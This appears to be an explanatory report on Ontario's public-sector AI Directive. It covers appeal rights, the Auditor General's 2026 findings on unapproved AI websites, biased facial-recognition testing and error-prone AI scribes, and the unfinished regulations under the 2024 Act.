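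The union that represents WSIB staff also alleges that the board is building a customer chatbot and plans to replace at least 30% of its customer service representatives. WSIB would not confirm or deny the project to The Safety Mag, and the union says WSIB denied its freedom of information requests. The Directive would require a disclosure once the public started using the chatbot, but not while WSIB was developing it.

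### Can a person challenge a decision?

People can challenge a decision only in the ways the law already allows. The Directive states that its avenue for information "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions", and that existing legal routes of appeal continue to apply. An applicant can use any appeal provided by the law behind a program, whether or not AI played a part in the decision. Under the accountability principle, people should also have a way to raise concerns about AI use, but the Directive does not require a ministry to reconsider a case in response.

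In the 2021 consultation, the Government of Ontario asked survey respondents to rank possible steps toward transparent AI. They ranked rights to address potential bias first, and the survey's examples were rights to plain language, to contest and to opt out. Rules to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, or when an algorithm had made a decision about them, came second. The Directive requires a form of that notice but creates no right to contest or opt out.

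The survey grouped the right to contest with other rights, so the ranking does not show how much respondents valued it by itself. The Government of Ontario's *Responses to Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey* (2022) also warns that some rankings may be unreliable because the questions were unclear. But the ranking is consistent with the summary of the wider consultation, in which participants wanted the right to contest the results of algorithmic decisions that had caused harm, and human review on request.

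In November 2025, the Government of Ontario still had its older framework page online, which promised processes to "challenge" decisions, almost a year after the Directive had ruled out a new avenue of review. By July 2026, the government had replaced "challenge" with the weaker "learn more about". In its current overview of AI policy, it sums up past consultations as a call for AI that is transparent, accountable and risk-managed, and does not mention the right to contest decisions.

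The current framework page does not explain the change. Officials probably made it because they consider the existing appeal routes sufficient and wanted the page to match the Directive. A fair argument for that position is that a person who wrongly loses a benefit needs it back, whether the mistake came from an officer or from software, and a separate appeal for AI cases could lead to disputes over which route applied.

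Ontario's privacy commissioner (IPC) and Human Rights Commission (OHRC) want people to have more rights when AI is involved. Their January 2026 *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* would give people the right to opt out of high-risk automated decisions and at least a right of review for other automated decisions. Institutions would also need a way to receive and respond to challenges about how an AI system reached a decision. The principles are not binding, but the IPC and OHRC plan to use them when they assess how organizations adopt AI.

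Existing appeals work poorly if people do not know what went wrong. In the heating example, an applicant might send in more proof of income without learning that the tool had misread a disability payment. A successful appeal would also fix only that applicant's case and leave the tool unchanged. Without creating a new appeal, Management Board of Cabinet could address part of this problem by requiring ministries to tell refused applicants what the AI system produced in their case and how the officer used it.

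## Who checks compliance, and what have they found?

Government officials do most of the checking on whether ministries follow the Directive. The main outside review is an audit that the Auditor General of Ontario published on May 12, 2026. The Auditor General concluded that the Ministry did not have consistently effective processes for governing AI, choosing secure tools or working out what staff it needed. Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions can apply their own laws to government AI, but they do not enforce the Directive.

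### Checks inside government

Each deputy minister must monitor how their ministry carries out the Directive, in addition to the annual report on AI uses and risks. The Office of the Chief Risk Officer, which oversees risk management across the Ontario Public Service, reviews ministries' risk information and advises them. The Chief Information Security Officer checks continuing compliance with cybersecurity rules. The Directive does not assign any official to test whether ministries follow the rest of it, and it sets no penalties for those that don't.

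The Ministry should track projects after the AI Executive Steering Committee endorses them, which could provide a central check. If a ministry wins endorsement by promising to compare error rates across groups every three months, but stops after the first comparison, someone outside the project needs to notice. Nobody had that job at the time of the audit. The Auditor General of Ontario did not specifically ask the Ministry to fix this in any of the audit's ten recommendations, and the Ministry did not mention it in its responses.

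### What the auditors examined

The audit covered January to November 2025, most of the Directive's first year. Auditors interviewed officials and members of the steering committee, read the AI strategy, the Directive and its guidance, and reviewed usage data and cybersecurity assessments. They also tested a selection of AI projects from fiscal years 2020/21 to 2024/25 against the Directive. Most of that period came before the Directive took effect, and the auditors published detailed results for only one system, so the audit doesn't show what share of government AI projects comply.

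Five of the recommendations went to the Ministry, which agreed with all of them, and five to Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency. The Ministry also described progress since November 2025, which the auditors have not verified and will examine in a follow-up report after two years. The legislature's public accounts committee scheduled a closed briefing on the audit for May 25, according to an agenda from the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2026).

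### Staff use of unapproved AI websites

Between April and August 2025, 12,000 OPS staff visited about 400 AI websites. Microsoft Defender, a security tool, scored 244 of those sites at five or lower out of ten, a range the Auditor General of Ontario treated as unsafe or unsecured. About 15% of the low-scoring sites had inappropriate content unrelated to work.

CP24 (2026) reported that thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites. That may be true, but the 12,000 figure covers all 400 sites, and the auditors did not say how many people visited the 244. They also counted sites rather than visits, so a site that one person opened once counts as much as one that hundreds used every day.

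The auditors did not report a confirmed leak of personal information through these sites, but the Ministry could not rule one out because it did not monitor whether staff uploaded such information. The Ministry was also slower than the federal and British Columbia governments to block an AI website with reported privacy and security problems. Those governments blocked the site in February 2025. The Ministry warned staff about it that month but did not block it until March.

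By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed the Ministry's optional course on responsible AI use, which had been available since January 2024. The Directive doesn't require the course, but it does require deputy ministers to make staff aware of their duties. Ministries could have done that in other ways, so the low completion rate doesn't prove a breach. Still, the course warned against the kind of public tools that many staff were using.

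The Ministry says it has since blocked high-risk AI websites and is setting up regular assessments to find others. It agreed that all staff should take the training course but was still deciding how to ensure that they did.

### Did few people use Copilot?

Between April 22 and August 18, 2025, Microsoft Copilot Chat made up about 6% of staff use of popular generative AI websites, although it was the only one approved for staff. The Auditor General of Ontario criticized the Ministry for tracking Copilot use without setting a target or examining why the rate was low. The Ministry replied that it had since created performance measures, and that education sessions had helped raise use to about 23,000 people a month. That is about 42% of the 55,000 staff.

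Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of use and the second is a number of users. If every employee used Copilot once a month and other chatbots 16 times, all of them would be Copilot users, but Copilot would account for just under 6% of use. The figures also come from different periods, and the Ministry did not give an updated share.

The user count is good evidence that many staff have tried the approved tool, but it doesn't address the auditors' main concern, that staff might put government information into less secure tools. To address that, the Ministry would have to report how much staff still use the other sites.

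Copilot's data protection turns on automatically in Microsoft's Edge browser, but staff can bypass it by using Chrome or Firefox without logging into their work account. The auditors recommended blocking Copilot on other browsers. The Ministry agreed that managing access was important, but committed only to more training and to evaluating options, which might include restrictions.

### The Document Verification Service

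The audit's most direct test of the Directive concerns the Document Verification Service, a system from the payments company Interac that will let people prove their identity online. Users take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face, and the system uses facial recognition to check that they are real and match their identity document. The Ministry expects people to eventually use the system to access services such as social assistance, so if it fails more often for some groups, it could delay essential help for those groups.

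The Ministry relied on two test reports from the vendor. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group the vendor described as "too small" and not diverse enough. The second, from February 2023, tested the part of the system that detects fakes, such as a photo held up to the camera. Its sample covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

A sample of 214 people is too small. If 5% of them belonged to a particular ethnic group, the vendor would have tested about 11 people from that group. Even if the system recognized all 11, its true failure rate for the group could be as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

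The Auditor General of Ontario found that the Ministry had not challenged these limitations and had no plan to do more representative testing or to monitor bias after launch. The product was also proprietary and did not explain how it reached its decisions. A person it rejected might not learn whether the cause was poor lighting, an old photo or a weakness in the system.

The auditors presented these gaps as failures to meet the three requirements missing from the published Directive, which cover representative data, explainable reasoning and diverse testing. Their table of requirements credits the Ministry for its information, so internal guidance is a more likely source. The evidence for the finding on data also doesn't match the requirement, because it concerns the people on whom the vendor tested the system, not the data used to train it.

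The auditors' central criticism is sound even without those three requirements. The published Directive requires AI systems to be valid and defines validity as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence" that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. A test on 214 people is weak evidence that a system works for a province of millions. Under the Directive's human rights principle, officials should also consider possible discriminatory outcomes when deciding whether to use AI.

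The Ministry responded that it was rolling out the service in phases, testing it on diverse users and offering alternatives such as in-person service. Those steps address the problem directly, though the Ministry gave no test results. It also said it was limiting AI systems to approved data sources and controlling their behaviour more strictly. That could help prevent a chatbot from inventing answers, but it would not show whether facial recognition fails more often for older people or people with darker skin.

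### No list of banned uses

The Auditor General of Ontario found that the Ministry had not identified any uses of AI that the government should ban. The auditors compared this with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits uses such as social scoring by governments. Social scoring means rating people's behaviour or characteristics and using the score to grant or deny them benefits.

An Ontario ministry that proposed such a system would have trouble showing that it was proportionate and respected human rights. But officials would have to decide this case by case, whereas a ban would settle the matter before anyone spent money on a project. The government could introduce a ban through the Directive or regulations under the 2024 Act.

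The auditors also found that the OPS AI Strategy lacked milestones, measurable outcomes and dedicated funding. The Ministry responded that the early strategy had focused on the technology needed to use AI responsibly. It agreed to study other jurisdictions' strategies, add clear priorities and set a timeline for regular reviews, but did not commit to banning any uses of AI.

### AI scribes and the limits of the Directive

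The audit of AI scribes shows how a provincial agency can shape the use of AI by people the Directive does not bind. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* reported that doctors had long asked for help with paperwork. Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors from which health providers could buy scribes. In tests with two simulated appointments, all 20 products made errors. Twelve recorded the wrong drug, and nine invented information or suggested treatment that no one had mentioned. The Auditor General of Ontario found that accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and that a vendor could get zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass. Supply Ontario refused to give these criteria more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores and require bias test results in future. It said it would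 consider live demonstrations and explore whether vendors could make doctors confirm that they had reviewed each note. Providers can also buy scribes elsewhere, so even a much better selection process would not protect every patient.

### Can the 2024 Act fill the gap?

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) allows cabinet to make binding AI rules for a much wider range of organizations than the Directive covers, including municipalities, hospitals, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. Its AI sections came into force on January 29, 2025, under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). But the AI duties apply only to organizations named in regulations, so they bind no one without such a regulation.

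In March 2026, the government filed two regulations under the Act, one on cybersecurity and one on children's data in schools. Law firm Hicks Morley's bulletin *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) noted that there was still no regulation on AI. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, a web guide to the rules that took effect that July, covers only those two regulations.

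The government could set rules for AI like those in its cybersecurity regulation, which requires hospitals, universities, school boards and others to assess their security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Act does not yet require hospitals to report similar problems with AI, such as an AI scribe recording a symptom the patient never mentioned.

The Law Commission of Ontario's criticism of the 2024 bill still applies to the Act as passed, whose sections do not mention human rights, public AI registries, risk categories or impact assessments. However, cabinet could add most of what the commission wanted by regulation. It could require organizations to publish information about their AI, take specified steps to manage risk and have a person oversee its use, and it could ban particular uses. The commission's complaint is therefore best understood as an objection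 to leaving all of this to cabinet, which can make, weaken or repeal a regulation without a vote in the legislature.

Privacy commissioner Patricia Kosseim's remark about "high-level principles" also concerned the missing regulations, which Global News reported would set clearer rules for hospitals, schools, Crown agencies and others. The Act permits these regulations but sets no deadline for them. Her criticism applies most strongly to hospitals and schools, because provincial agencies already have to follow the Directive's risk process.

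Regulations would also have limits. Under the Act, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of a decision. Suppose a regulation required human oversight of benefit decisions, and a ministry let an AI system refuse an application without it. The breach alone would not overturn the refusal, so the applicant would need another ground for appeal. The Act also creates no private duty of care, which would make it harder to sue over a breach, and it sets no fines.

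### What the two commissions want

On January 21, 2026, the privacy commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published joint principles for responsible AI. They also wrote to Michelle DiEmanuele, the Secretary of Cabinet and head of the OPS, with a comparison of their principles and the Directive. In the letter, which is on the Commission's website, they diplomatically called the two documents complementary and said the comparison was meant to make them easier to apply without adding to the burden on users. The commissioners were blunter in public, calling their guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government's AI regulations were unfinished, Global News reported.

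The comparison credits the Directive with asking whether a ministry should use AI at all and with requiring that AI benefit the public, for which the commissioners have no separate principle. Elsewhere, the commissioners ask for more than the Directive does. They want institutions to verify how a system performs in real conditions instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. If the Ministry had followed that advice with the Document Verification Service, it could not have accepted the two vendor reports without further verification.

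The commissioners also want institutions to assess the effects on privacy and human rights from the start, keep records of the models and training data they use, and protect employees who report problems. They warn that treating everyone the same can still be discriminatory. For example, a ministry might require every applicant to smile for a face scan, which could be much harder for people with facial paralysis.

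*AI Governance Reimagined*, a bulletin from the law firm Lerners, points out that the principles are only recommendations. But the commissions have other powers. The privacy commissioner oversees compliance with privacy law, and the Human Rights Commission can hold public inquiries and take part in litigation. A ministry could therefore complete every step of the Directive's risk process and still face a privacy investigation or a discrimination case.

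That oversight also covers some institutions that the Directive does not. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's audit, the privacy commissioner received a report in December 2024 that an unapproved AI transcription tool, used by a former staff member, had recorded patient information at a hospital meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. Scassa wrote that the joint principles fill a gap left by the province's delay in regulating public-sector AI. They fill it only partly, because an institution can ignore them until it breaks a law that one of the commissions oversees.

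### The two-year review

The government's own next check on the Directive is the first two-year review, which is due now. The Associate Deputy Minister for Policy, Archives and Data must review both the Directive and its supporting material and recommend any changes, which Management Board of Cabinet or its Secretary can then approve. The government does not require the Associate Deputy Minister to consult the public or publish the review, so it could take place without outsiders knowing.

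The review coincides with a new provincial AI Industrial Strategy, released on November 30, 2026, which is mostly about jobs, investment and business use of AI. Freeman (2026), in *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*, reports that responsible public-sector AI governance and safety is one of the strategy's main themes. In *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy institute, criticizes the strategy for relying on frameworks meant to build public trust, some of which don't exist yet, rather than on a law about AI. One planned framework covers responsible AI use, but it is unclear whether it would change the Directive, add to it or deal mainly with private companies.
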